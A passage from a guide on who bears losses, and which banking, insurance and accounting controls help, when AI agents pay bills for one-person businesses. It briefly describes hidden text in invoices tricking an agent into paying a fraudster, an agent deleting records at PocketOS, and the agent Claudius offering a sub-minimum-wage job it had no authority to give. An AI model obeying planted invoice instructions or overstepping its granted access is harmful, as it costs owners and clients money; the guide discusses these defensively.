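The owner's sister might live in another city and have her own login, computer and email account. A thief who broke into the shop's computer would also have to trick her or steal her login. If that login can only release payments that someone else has started, the owner takes little risk by involving her.

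She also needs enough information to know when to refuse a payment. With a list of the shop's suppliers and their usual amounts, she could spot a $1,900 payment to an unfamiliar company. She probably couldn't tell whether the shop had received 50 boxes or 60 unless she also saw the delivery note. If a payment looks odd, she should call the owner instead of replying to an email, because a thief may control the shop's mailbox.

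The main drawback is delay. If the sister is away for a week, large payments have to wait, so it makes sense to name a second outsider or schedule bills early. Asking her to release only payments that exceed $500 or go to new suppliers makes approval fatigue less likely. An accountant could do the same job for a fee.

### When the agent itself makes the payment

A thief sent Choice's wire, whereas an agent's mistaken payment comes from a system that the owner chose to give access to. This difference matters to the first of the four questions, which Goodwin considers largely settled in US law. A user who gives login details to someone else, human or AI, is responsible for what follows unless the bank failed to follow its own security procedure or knew that the user had withdrawn permission.

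If the shop's agent misreads $150 as $1,500, the owner has to ask the supplier for the money back and should not expect the bank to refund it. The owner probably also bears the loss if hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a criminal, since the agent used access the owner had given it. An owner who disconnects an agent should tell the bank in writing the same day, because a later payment might otherwise still count as authorized.

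The owner may have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers these disputes unresolved when one side alleges that the agent exceeded its authority. The result would depend on what the user told the agent, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist. The owner should therefore keep dated copies of the agent's instructions and logs where the agent can't edit them.

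#### Businesses and consumers in the US

US law protects consumers more than businesses when a login is stolen. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that federal rules typically cap consumers' losses from unauthorized transactions at $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards, if they give their bank adequate notice. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers, applies only to consumer accounts, so it does not cover the shop's business account.

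Consumers may lose much of this advantage when they let an agent pay. Goodwin explains that under Regulation E, a transfer counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent the login details, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Lande (2026), however, argues in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability to consumers. Someone who pays by credit card can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss.

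Banks are also changing their terms. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo updated its online terms to make customers' responsibility for their agents explicit. In December, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* describes major banks' efforts to keep agents out of customers' accounts entirely and lawyers' expectations of litigation. The shop's owner should check that the bank allows an agent to log in before setting up any of these arrangements.

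#### The position in the UK

The smallest British businesses have some protections that US businesses lack, but it is unclear how these apply to agents. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical tiny business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000 and sends money to a fraudster because of hidden text in one of them. The business might get its money back in two ways.

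One rule requires banks to refund unauthorized payments, meaning those the customer did not consent to. But customers can consent in advance, and this owner had told the agent to pay invoices. The bank could argue that this consent covered the false invoice. The owner could reply that consent to pay a supplier does not include paying whoever planted instructions in an invoice.

The other is the UK's reimbursement scheme for customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Since October 2024 it has covered consumers, charities and microenterprises, so this business would qualify. But the rules refer to a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and they do not settle whether deceiving software, as the fraudster did here, counts.

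The reimbursement scheme doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, because no fraudster is involved. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, gives the examples of an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice and one that pays for goods the business is disputing. In such cases, the owner would have to show that the payment was outside the agent's authority.

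| What happened | US business | US consumer | UK microenterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen login | The business, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | Mostly the bank | Usually the bank |
| A fraudster tricked the agent | Probably the business | Probably the consumer | Unclear |
| The agent paid a real supplier too much | The business, unless the supplier refunds it | The consumer, unless the supplier refunds it | Unclear, but probably the business |

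The table shows who is likely to bear the loss. Consumers are much better protected than US businesses when a thief steals a login, but only slightly better protected when an agent makes a mistake.

In July 2026 the UK government opened a review of payment rules with its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). According to Ashfords, the review covers whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. In the meantime, Ashfords recommends setting specific limits on consent, such as approved payees, maximum amounts and an end date. "Pay the suppliers on this list, at the account numbers on this list, up to £500" would give the owner a much better argument than "pay my invoices".

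British banks may also refuse such payments. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK's financial regulator has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities accepting them could create.

### What the card companies promise

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from some mistakes by AI agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

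- The customer has a US credit card that American Express issued.
- American Express has registered the agent.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has confirmed.
- The purchase differs from that record.
- The customer has tried to return the goods, where possible.

Suppose the shop's owner confirms an order for 60 rolls of packing tape at no more than $200, and the agent buys 600. This looks like an eligible error, and the protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges. If the owner had asked for "the best tape", American Express might reject the claim because nobody can verify what "best" meant. The company can also change the terms at any time.

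American Express described the protection as a future service when it published these terms, and it had not finished the specification for registering agents. By November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* was describing American Express as the only credit card provider that protected customers against incorrect purchases by AI. An owner should confirm that the protection has started and covers business cards, and that the agent is registered.

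Visa's rules are mainly about preventing and documenting disputes. According to Goodwin, companies that let users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. These records could help an owner prove what the agent had permission to buy, but they don't guarantee a refund. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance for agents.

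The shop pays its suppliers by bank transfer, so none of this protects most of its payments. Paying for some purchases by card could help if the supplier accepts cards, particularly for one-off orders of goods that are easy to describe.

### What insurance covers

General liability insurance covers claims that others make against a business, such as a customer's injury claim or a competitor's complaint about an advertisement. It would not normally repay money that the shop's agent sent to the wrong account, but it could apply if the agent copied a competitor's photograph into an advertisement or defamed the competitor.

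US insurers can now exclude claims like these. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies, introduced an optional exclusion called CG 40 47. It excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that create text, images or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers worry that one faulty system could cause thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little claims history to base prices on.

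It isn't clear how many small businesses have the exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost coverage. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) finds similar exclusions spreading through professional liability policies, which cover claims over bad work or advice. The exclusion may come in an attachment to a renewal, so an owner should search the whole document for "artificial intelligence".

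Cyber insurance has moved in the opposite direction. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026), an opinion article, describes leading cyber insurers that explicitly cover security failures caused by AI and payments someone makes on instructions from a faked voice or video. But the limit for AI claims may be much lower than the policy's main limit, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

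Salangsang also warns that cyber insurance policies are usually written for break-ins. When an agent deletes records with a password it already has, as happened at PocketOS, there is no intruder and the policy may not pay. Crime insurance has a similar gap. It generally covers theft and fraud, and an agent that pays a real supplier twice has not stolen anything.

| Loss at the online shop | Insurance that might pay | Likely problem |
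|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen bank login | Crime or cyber | A low limit for stolen payments |
| A faked voice persuades the owner to release a payment | Cyber | A low limit for AI claims |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster | Perhaps crime or cyber | Nobody broke in, and the fraudster deceived software |
| The agent pays a real supplier twice | Probably none | No theft or intruder |
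| The agent deletes the order records | Perhaps cyber | The agent had permission to log in |
| The agent copies a competitor's photograph | General liability | CG 40 47 may exclude it |

New insurance may fill some of these gaps. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million and wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions, and insure the remaining risk. A one-person business may find this too expensive or may not qualify.

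These policies use new wording that courts have had little time to interpret. Before relying on a policy, the owner should describe the hidden-text invoice to the insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would cover the loss and how much it would pay.

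## Hiring an accountant or another outside reviewer

A bank can refuse a payment above the shop's limit, and an insurer may repay some losses, but neither can tell whether the shop owed the money. An outside accountant can find out from the invoices and delivery records. Because the accountant did not write the agent's instructions, they may also question a wrong price that the owner believes is correct.

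*Internal Control Considerations*, an article from British Columbia's professional body for accountants (CPABC), suggests sending the expense claims of executives who report directly to the board to an independent accounting firm. Such an executive is in much the same position as a sole owner. In the article's fictionalized example, a company required supervisors to approve employees' expenses but waived this for one such executive. He claimed personal expenses until a clerk noticed that the card number on his altered invoices was not the company's.

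### What an owner can buy

The simplest service is a bookkeeper who compares the ledger with the bank statement every month and asks about anything that doesn't match. Accountants also sell four more formal services, which the International Federation of Accountants compares in IFAC's *Choosing the Right Service* (2020):

- **Agreed-upon procedures:** The accountant performs a list of checks that the client has agreed to, and reports the findings without giving an opinion.
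- **Compilation:** The accountant helps turn the business's figures into financial statements, with no assurance that they are right.
- **Review:** The accountant asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit together, such as packaging costs that doubled while sales stayed flat. This gives limited assurance.
- **Audit:** The accountant works out where the statements are most likely to be wrong, tests those areas and gives an opinion. This gives high but not absolute assurance.

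| Service | What it tests | What it leaves out | Longest wait before a fault surfaces | Typical price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bookkeeper | The ledger against the bank statement | Whether the goods arrived, unless the owner asks | About 40 days | $250–499 a month |
| Agreed checks, every quarter | Whatever is on the list | Everything else | About 4 months | $1,500–5,800 each time |
| Compilation, every year | Very little | Whether the figures are true | It may never surface | Less than an audit |
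| Review, every year | Whether the totals make sense | Individual payments | About 15 months, if the totals look odd | $1,500–10,000 |
| Audit, every year | Selected payments, balances and controls | Most payments | About 15 months, if the fault is large | $4,000 to over $15,000 |

The waits are based on the assumption that the bookkeeper finishes ten days after the month ends, the agreed checks take a month, and the yearly services take three months.

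The prices are rough, and few of them come from businesses like the shop. The bookkeeping figure is the most common range in Ignition's *The end of hourly billing* (2025), a survey of 219 US accounting firms that use Ignition's billing software. Only 29% of the firms charged in that range, and 80% planned to raise their prices in 2026, by 5–10% on average. The figure for agreed checks is what accounting firms have charged small towns, according to the Montana Department of Administration's *FY2026 Town Financial Reviews* (2026). The National Council of Nonprofits' *Why a nonprofit might conduct an audit even when the law doesn't* describes compilations and reviews as cheaper alternatives to an audit.

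Estimates vary most for audits. Associa, which manages homeowners' associations, puts their audits at $4,000 to $6,000 and reviews at $1,500 to $2,000. *Why do nonprofits need financial statement services*, by the accounting firm PBMares, says audits generally cost more than $15,000 however small the organization is. An advisory committee to the SEC discussed a range of $3,000 to $10,000 a year for an audit or a review, according to Forvis Mazars' *SEC to Consider Crowdfunding Changes* (2024). A homeowners' association collects the same fees from the same people every month, so its books are probably easier to audit than those of a shop with stock and 300 payments a month.

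Audits may also become harder to buy. In *What small firm CPAs need to know*, Otero advises small accounting firms on behalf of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). She reports that many feel they spend as much time on compliance as on the audit itself, and suggests that firms with only a few audit clients consider giving them up. Montana also attributes rising audit fees to a shortage of firms.

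### What the formal services miss

Compilations, reviews and audits are mainly for lenders, investors and others who need to trust the financial statements as a whole. An owner who wants to know whether the agent paid the right suppliers may learn little from them.

A compilation is the least useful for this purpose. Journal of Accountancy's *A refresher on fraud and the responsibility for its detection* recommends warning clients that they cannot rely on a compilation to reveal errors, fraud or other wrongdoing. Unlike a review or an audit, a compilation doesn't require the accountant to be independent of the client, though AICPA's *What is the difference between a compilation, review, and audit* (2023) explains that the report must disclose any lack of independence.

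According to Redpath, an accounting firm, a review does not include detailed testing of transactions, confirmations from third parties or procedures to detect fraud. The accountant must still ask managers whether they know of any fraud and get their answer in writing. The shop's only manager is the owner, who may know only what the agent has reported. An accountant who suspects fraud should preferably tell someone senior to the people involved, but if the owner is a suspect, there is no one more senior to tell.

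An audit tests transactions, but it looks for errors large enough to matter to someone reading the statements. A duplicate payment of $400 probably isn't that large. The Journal of Accountancy says that even a properly planned audit can miss large errors, especially when managers cause them deliberately.

Yearly services are also slow to catch theft. Suppose the owner relied on the $2,000 daily cap and left all the checking to outsiders. A thief could take the $500 of the cap that the shop doesn't normally use each day. The bookkeeper should notice after 40 days, when the thief would have about $20,000. The auditor might notice after 15 months, when the total would be about $228,000.

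### Towns where one person does two jobs

Minnesota requires outside checks of towns that let one person both keep the records and hold the money, jobs normally split between a clerk and a treasurer. According to the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Current Audit Revenue Thresholds*, these towns must have an audit every year if their revenue exceeds $1 million. The rest need only agreed-upon procedures once every five years. Under the statute (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), the person doing the check picks the year at random, so a dishonest clerk can't fix only the books that will be checked.

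Oregon also prefers agreed checks for small local governments, and replaced reviews with these "agreed-upon procedures" from January 2024, according to *Legislative Update*, a notice about the state's audit law. A government that chooses this option must have a bond, which can repay it if an official steals. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Agreed-Upon Procedures (AUP)* sets the minimum bond at 10% of revenue or $25,000, whichever is higher.

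These rules are evidence of what two states consider proportionate, but they don't prove that agreed checks find more fraud than reviews do. Five years is also far too long to leave an agent unchecked. A town at least has a board that can look at the bank reconciliations in the meantime.

The checks themselves are easier to copy. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Agreed-Upon Procedures Guide for Small Entities* (2026) says that most small entities probably can't have adequate internal controls. It therefore has the accountant recompute two bank reconciliations, confirm account balances with the bank, trace a sample of payments to their invoices, and inspect unusual ledger entries.

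### A list of checks for the agent

The shop's owner could ask an accountant to do the following every quarter:

1. Get the list of payments directly from the bank, using a read-only login, and ask the bank to confirm every account in the business's name.
2. Compare the account number on every payment with the owner's list of suppliers.
3. Pick 25 payments with a random number generator. Compare each with the invoice, the order and a delivery record from the courier or supplier.
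4. Compare the bank's limits, the approval threshold and each login's permissions with the copy that the owner signed last quarter. List every change, with its date and the login that made it.
5. Compare the agent's activity log with the copy in storage that the agent can't edit. Report any missing or altered entries, and any payment on the bank's list that the log omits.
6. Inspect every correction the agent made to the ledger, and list those without a supporting document.
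7. Send the report to the owner's private email address, and call the owner the same day about any payment to an unlisted account.

The last step keeps the agent, which manages the shop's mailbox, from intercepting the report. The accountant should also choose which week to start, for the same reason that Minnesota's examiners choose the year.

The sample size of 25 follows Minnesota's guide, which recommends that number for any group of more than 250. The shop makes about 900 payments a quarter. If 2% were faulty, a sample of 25 would include at least one faulty payment about 40% of the time, and four quarterly samples would include at least one about 87% of the time. Even if all 25 were sound, the fault rate could still be as high as 11%. The second step is better at catching payments to the wrong account, because a spreadsheet can compare all 900 account numbers.

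#### Writing checks that give a clear answer

Two accountants who do the same agreed check should get much the same result. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) explains that under the US standard, accountants should accept such work only if they expect reasonably consistent findings. A request to list every payment to an account that is not on the owner's list would meet this condition, while a request to look for suspicious payments would not.

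The owner should also say how small a difference the accountant can ignore. Oregon tells its accountants that they can't dismiss a difference as immaterial unless the procedure sets a threshold. The shop's owner might set it at $1 to avoid a page of rounding errors.

The accountant's report lists facts. In the Minnesota auditor's sample report (2026), for example, the accountant found that two of five unusual ledger entries showed no evidence of review, and that the entity filed a tax report two days late. For the shop, the accountant might report finding that 24 of the 25 payments agreed with their documents, but finding no delivery record for a payment of $310. The owner then has to find out why that record is missing.

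The owner must acknowledge in writing that the procedures suit their purpose, although the accountant may help design them. If the procedures don't include a check for unpaid bills, the accountant has no duty to look for them. The owner could add such a check by having the accountant ask five regular suppliers what the shop owes. However, Minnesota tells accountants to report anything important they come across outside these procedures that contradicts the records.

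#### Keeping the price down

At Montana's prices, four formal engagements would cost between $6,000 and $23,200 a year. The shop might pay less because its list is shorter than a town's. A formal report is useful mainly if a lender or business partner will rely on it. An owner who is the only reader can have the same checks done as ordinary consulting work, without a formal report.

Montana also lets neighboring towns choose one accounting firm together and bring their records to one place, as long as each town signs its own contract. Several shop owners could do the same. If their agents all use the same software, the accountant might learn which mistakes to expect.

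The Montana Department of Administration's *Standard Financial Review Contract* caps the accountant's fee and lets a town withhold 10% until it has received and accepted the final report. A shop owner who hires an accountant could copy the cap. But the last 10% should be due on delivery, because an accountant who has to wait for the owner's acceptance has a reason to soften bad news.

### How outside review fails

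An outsider can become the one person the owner has to trust. If the shop's bookkeeper can pay suppliers, keep the ledger and reconcile it, they hold the same combination of duties as the employees in the New Zealand court cases. The owner should give the bookkeeper read-only access to the bank and have someone else do the agreed checks. Oregon suggests a similar division, with one accountant preparing the financial statements and another checking them.

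Even an honest outside firm can shut down suddenly, as Bench, a bookkeeping company with thousands of small-business customers, did in December 2024. Another company agreed to buy it a few days later, but until then its customers had to worry about their records just before tax season. An owner should keep a recent copy of the ledger in a format that other software can open.

#### Records that come from the person under review

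Outside accountants audited the city of Dixon, Illinois, while its comptroller, Rita Crundwell, stole about $54 million over two decades. She moved the city's money into a secret bank account and wrote false invoices from the state of Illinois to explain the transfers. The theft came to light in 2011, when a clerk filling in for Crundwell asked the bank for all the city's statements. In 2013 the accountants and the bank agreed to pay the city $40 million to settle its claims.

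Minnesota's guide notes that asking a bank to confirm balances can also reveal other accounts under the same tax number. Such a request might have exposed Crundwell's account years earlier. The shop's accountant also needs outside evidence, because the agent could supply a convincing invoice for every payment, including a false one that had fooled the agent itself. The third check therefore uses delivery records from the courier or supplier.

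#### A reviewer who depends on the client

Bernard Madoff's accountant, David Friehling, ran a tiny firm and had money invested with Madoff. He certified Madoff's accounts for years without properly auditing them, and pleaded guilty to fraud charges in 2009. His firm had told the AICPA that it did no audits, which let it avoid peer review, in which another accounting firm inspects an auditor's work.

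The shop's fee probably won't matter much to an established accountant, but it could matter to a bookkeeper with three clients. That bookkeeper would still have little reason to hide the agent's mistakes, but more reason to stay quiet about the owner's. An owner who hires an accounting firm for an audit or review should ask to see its latest peer review report.

#### A reviewer who uses the same AI

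Otero recommends that accountants use AI tools to organize documents and flag inconsistencies. AI models often make the same mistakes, so if the shop's accountant gives an invoice to a model similar to the agent's, that model may repeat the agent's misreading. The owner would then get another AI review instead of the human check they paid for.

This risk is an inference from tests of AI models, since there is no well-known case of a business losing money this way. A cheap remedy is to specify in the third check that a person must read the 25 invoices. The accountant can still use software to compare the 900 account numbers.

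### Cheaper reviewers

A relative or another owner may do part of the job for free. There is little direct evidence on how well such people review an agent's work, so the table is based mainly on what each would know and could gain.

| Reviewer | What they can judge | Independent of the agent? | Independent of the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another owner, in exchange for the same help | Whether prices and quantities are normal | Yes, if they read the original documents | Partly, since each may want an easy review |
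| A family member | Whether a payee is new or a total is unusual | Yes, with the bank's own list | Rarely, especially if they share the owner's income |
| A part-time finance officer | Prices, unusual ledger entries and whether the limits make sense | Yes, unless they rely on the agent's reports | Partly, since the owner pays them |

Another owner is probably the best judge of whether the shop should have bought something. Someone who sells similar goods would know that $840 is too much for 60 rolls of packing tape. But a competitor would also learn the shop's suppliers and prices, so an owner in another town or a slightly different trade is safer.

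Two owners who review each other may both be lenient because each expects leniency in return. Three owners can avoid this direct exchange if the first checks the second, the second checks the third, and the third checks the first. Each could spend an hour a month checking ten payments picked at random from the bank's own list.

A family member needs less knowledge to be useful. They could receive the bank's alerts and ask about every new payee, which would catch some payments to criminals. But they are a poor safeguard against the owner's dishonesty, because reporting a false tax return might cost their household money.

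A part-time finance officer can do most of this well but costs much more. In Ignition's survey, the most common price for finance officer and controller services was more than $2,500 a month, or over $30,000 a year. The shop pays its suppliers and couriers about $540,000 a year, so the fee would equal more than 5% of those payments. Hiring a finance officer makes sense mainly for an owner who also needs help with pricing, borrowing or growth.

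### AI bookkeeping with an accountant's signature

Some companies sell AI bookkeeping and human review together. Balance, a startup, advertises books that are "run by AI, signed off by real accountants". Its agent, Bea, categorizes transactions, reconciles accounts and writes reports, and Balance's accountants review the books and file tax returns.

Balance's launch announcement does not define "signed off", and the phrase does not match any of the four services that IFAC describes. An accountant could sign after tracing 25 payments to their invoices, or after glancing at a page of totals. Balance also calls its books "audit-ready", which means they should be easy to audit, not that anyone has audited them.

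The sign-off could still be valuable. Even the best model in Mercor's accounting test rarely got everything right, so a competent accountant should find plenty to correct. But an accountant who approves AI-prepared books all day may develop the same fatigue as programmers who approve an agent's commands. A flat monthly price, which Balance also advertises, gives any such company a reason to keep the review short.

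The accountant also works for the company whose AI kept the books. That separates the accountant from the shop's owner, but it doesn't make them an independent reviewer of the bookkeeping. The shop's owner should get answers to four questions in the contract:

- Does a licensed accountant look at the books every month, or only at tax time?
- How many transactions does that person compare with source documents, and who chooses them?
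- Does the customer get a list of the errors found?
- Who pays for penalties or corrections if the accountant missed an error?

An owner can also test the service by noting a few real but unusual transactions before the month ends, such as a refund or a payment split between two orders. If the books treat all of them correctly, or the accountant asks about them, a person or a program is reviewing the entries. If the accountant signs off on a wrong entry, that is a good reason to look for another service.

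### Certificates for agents

Common credentials such as SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may help an owner assess the company that sells the agent, but they are usually less useful for judging how well the agent pays invoices.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over other areas such as "processing integrity", which covers whether the system processes data completely and accurately. A report that covers only security would contain little about misread invoices. The owner should ask for a Type 2 report, in which the accountant tests the controls over several months, because a Type 1 report covers only their design on one date.

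ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A company can meet it by identifying risks, assigning responsibility and reviewing its own procedures, and still sell an agent that makes many bookkeeping errors. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that appeared in 2025, is closer to what an owner needs because it includes technical tests of the agent. The owner should still check which tasks the tests covered and whether the vendor has changed the model since.

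None of these certificates covers the access the owner grants. A certified agent can still empty the account if the shop's owner gives it the main bank password.

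## Choosing controls for three one-person businesses

Few owners need every control described so far. The right choice depends mostly on what the agent can do without the owner and on whose money it handles. An online shop, a freelancer and a lawyer who holds clients' money should therefore use very different controls.

### Pricing a control

An owner can estimate what a control is worth in an average year with a subtraction:

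Yearly benefit = expected loss without the control − expected loss with it − its price − the owner's time

The expected loss is the yearly chance of a fault multiplied by its cost. ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses much the same method. In its example, a company suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, and antivirus software costing €25,000 a year would block 80% of them. The expected loss falls from €75,000 to €15,000, a saving of €60,000, which leaves the company €35,000 better off after paying for the software.

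All the figures for the three businesses below are illustrative. They value the owner's time at $50 an hour.

### The online shop

Suppose the shop's agent can send up to $2,000 a day from an account with a large balance, and the owner checks the payments every 30 days. Each year there is a 10% chance of a fault that loses the full $2,000 every day until someone notices. The fault would cost $60,000 by the exposure formula, so the expected loss is $6,000 a year.

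The owner could add a weekly review by an accountant, do the half-hour Monday check personally, or have the bank send a daily list of payments to a phone the agent can't access. Reading that list takes two minutes a day, or about 12 hours a year.

| Added to the 30-day review | Expected yearly loss | Price and owner's time | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Weekly review by an accountant | $1,400 | $2,400 | $2,200 |
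| Monday check by the owner | $1,400 | About $1,300 | About $3,300 |
| Daily alert that the owner reads | $200 | About $600 | About $5,200 |
| Daily alert and accountant | $200 | About $3,000 | About $2,800 |

Once the owner turns on the alert, only $200 of expected loss remains, so a $2,400 accountant is no longer worth hiring for this risk alone. An owner should start with the cheapest control and recalculate before buying the next one. The $2,400 price is also a low estimate, since the most common range for monthly bookkeeping in Ignition's survey starts at $3,000 a year.

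A fixed limit can cost even less. If the agent pays from the separate $12,000 account, and the owner tops it up only after checking the payments, the expected loss is at most $1,200. A weekly check by an accountant would then save nothing, because a fault this fast would empty the account in six days.

In the US, checking the account daily also helps with unauthorized debits, in which someone else pulls money out of it. *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), from Nacha, which writes the rules for these transfers, lists the standard return period as two days for debits coded as business and 60 days for those coded as consumer. EPCOR's *Unauthorized ACH Transactions* explains that the bank must return a business debit by the opening of business on the second banking day after it settles. If a debit settles on Monday, the owner should tell the bank by Tuesday. This right of return does not help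 with payments that the agent itself sent.

#### How far to trust the answer

ENISA warns that people can easily manipulate these calculations. It quotes an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier, in which a $20 million loss with odds of 1 in 10,000 a year justifies spending $2,000. If a vendor finds a web page with odds of 1 in 1,000, a product costing ten times as much looks like a good investment.

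It is safer to work out the yearly chance of a fault at which a control breaks even. The accountant reduces the cost of a fault by $46,000, so paying $2,400 makes sense if the chance is above about 5%. The alert breaks even at about 1%. An owner who thinks the chance is between 2% and 20% can choose the alert with some confidence, but can't be sure the accountant is worth the money.

The answer also depends on how fast a thief takes the money. If a thief took only $500 a day to stay hidden, the expected loss would be $1,500 with a 30-day review and $350 with a weekly one, so the accountant would cost $2,400 and reduce the expected loss by $1,150.

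ENISA recommends using an organization's own history of incidents instead of a vendor's study. This works well for frequent errors, such as misread invoices, but not for rare ones. Even if the yearly chance of a serious fault were 50%, half of all shops would get through their first year without one.

An average can also make a dangerous risk look harmless. The $6,000 average comes from losing nothing in nine years out of ten and $60,000 in the tenth, which might close the shop. Before comparing prices, the owner should lower the cap or the account balance until the shop could survive the worst loss.

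#### Faults that the alert misses

A daily list of payments won't reveal some faults, such as a payment for goods that never arrived. The next table assumes that the 30-day review finds whatever the alert missed, unless an accountant's weekly check finds it first.

| Share of faults the alert misses | Expected loss without the accountant | Expected loss with the accountant | Saved by the accountant |
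|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| 20% | $1,360 | $440 | $920 |
| 50% | $3,100 | $800 | $2,300 |
| 60% | $3,680 | $920 | $2,760 |

At $2,400, the accountant is worth hiring only if the alert misses more than about 52% of faults. The owner's Monday check costs less and is worthwhile if the alert misses more than about 28%, which is plausible because the alert includes no orders or delivery records.

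The better reason to hire an accountant is to catch a fault that the owner would miss at every check, perhaps because the owner believes a wrong price is correct. The median fraud in ACFE's study lasted 12 months. A fault that cost $500 a day would cost $182,500 over a year, while an accountant who checked weekly and recognized the fault could limit the loss to $3,500. With the same 10% yearly chance of a fault, hiring the accountant would save money if more than about 13% of faults were of this kind.

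These slow faults don't require a weekly visit. A quarterly check that ended them after four months would achieve about two-thirds of the saving and might cost much less, but the accountant would have to open the contracts and delivery records.

Based on these figures, the shop's owner should set the limits first, turn on the alert and keep the Monday check. An accountant's quarterly checks are worth adding if the price is modest, especially if they also cover other risks such as sales tax.

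### A freelancer whose agent only drafts

A freelance translator has an agent that reads clients' emails and drafts replies, quotes and invoices. The agent can't send anything or make payments, so the translator keeps authorization and custody.

In Anthropic's office shop, the AI agent Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to act as its security officer. A colleague had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. If Claudius had been able to draft messages but not send them, a person could have deleted the offer before the employee saw it.

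The translator's main risk is sending a bad draft without reading it. Suppose there is a 50% yearly chance of sending a quote with a wrong price and losing $1,000, for an expected loss of $500. Checking the price, the recipient and the account number on 100 documents a year, at 30 seconds each, would take 50 minutes, worth about $42. If these checks caught 80% of the bad quotes, they would save an expected $400. Hiring an accountant for $2,400 would cost almost five times the expected loss.

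A wrong account number on an invoice could send a client's payment to a stranger. The translator can avoid this by typing the number into a template once and keeping the template where the agent can't edit it.

The agent could still expose clients' documents. Corbeels (2026), in *AI Agent Security Risks for Small Businesses*, warns that businesses often connect an agent to far more data than its task needs. Corbeels relies on one company's analysis, but limiting the agent's access is sensible and takes little effort. The translator should give the agent only the folder for the current job and turn off web access while it handles confidential documents.

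Some email services grant a single permission that covers both drafting and sending. The translator can check for this by asking the agent to email the translator's second address. If the message arrives, the agent has more access than the translator intended, and the calculation above no longer applies.

### A solicitor who holds clients' money

A solicitor in England works alone and holds £300,000 for clients who are buying houses. An AI agent keeps the ledgers. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that all the money disappears, and an outside reviewer who charges £5,000 a year would halve that chance. The expected annual loss would fall from £3,000 to £1,500, so the reviewer would cost £3,500 a year more than they save.

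The solicitor needs the reviewer anyway, because the money belongs to clients who never agreed to take this risk to save the solicitor £3,500. The calculation also requires an honest estimate of every cause of loss, including theft by the solicitor, who will probably put the chance of that at zero. Controls that report only to the solicitor can't protect against such theft, because the solicitor can override them.

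Solicitors' firms in England and Wales that hold clients' money generally need a yearly report from an independent accountant, according to *Planning for and completing an accountant's report* by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). A firm is exempt if the client money it holds averages no more than £10,000 and never exceeds £250,000 on the dates when it reconciles its accounts. The accountant must by law tell the SRA immediately about any evidence of theft or fraud involving clients' money. The SRA also expects to hear if an accountant loses the job because they intended to report serious breaches, so a solicitor can't quietly replace a critical accountant.

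#### A plan to require another person

Each firm also has a compliance officer for finance, who must report serious breaches. A sole practitioner can fill this role themselves. In June, the SRA's *Client money in legal services* (2026) set out a plan to end this arrangement for firms with a turnover above £600,000 or more than £2 million of clients' money. About 430 firms with a sole owner-manager would have had to appoint someone else or change how they make decisions. The Sole Practitioners Group estimated that an outside officer would cost £5,000 to £12,000 or more a year.

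The Law Society, which represents solicitors, objected that owners would still control their firms whoever held the role. The SRA replied that the protection the officer provides could disappear if one person both makes the major decisions and checks them. *SRA announces "pause" to compliance officer rule changes* (Rose, 2026) reports that the SRA paused the plan in September under pressure from the profession. In October, the SRA confirmed that the rules would not start in January 2027 and said it would test alternatives (Rose, 2026, *SRA pushes "proactive supervision" as it mulls compliance role reform*).

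The Law Society's objection is a good reason to doubt that an officer whom the owner chooses and pays would stop a determined thief. It is less persuasive against the accountant's yearly report, because the accountant has a legal duty to the SRA.

#### Checks between the accountant's visits

A yearly visit is too infrequent to be the only check. In ACFE's study, frauds found by external audit had lasted a median of 18 months, compared with eight months for those found by account reconciliation. The two methods may find different kinds of fraud, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reconciling more often.

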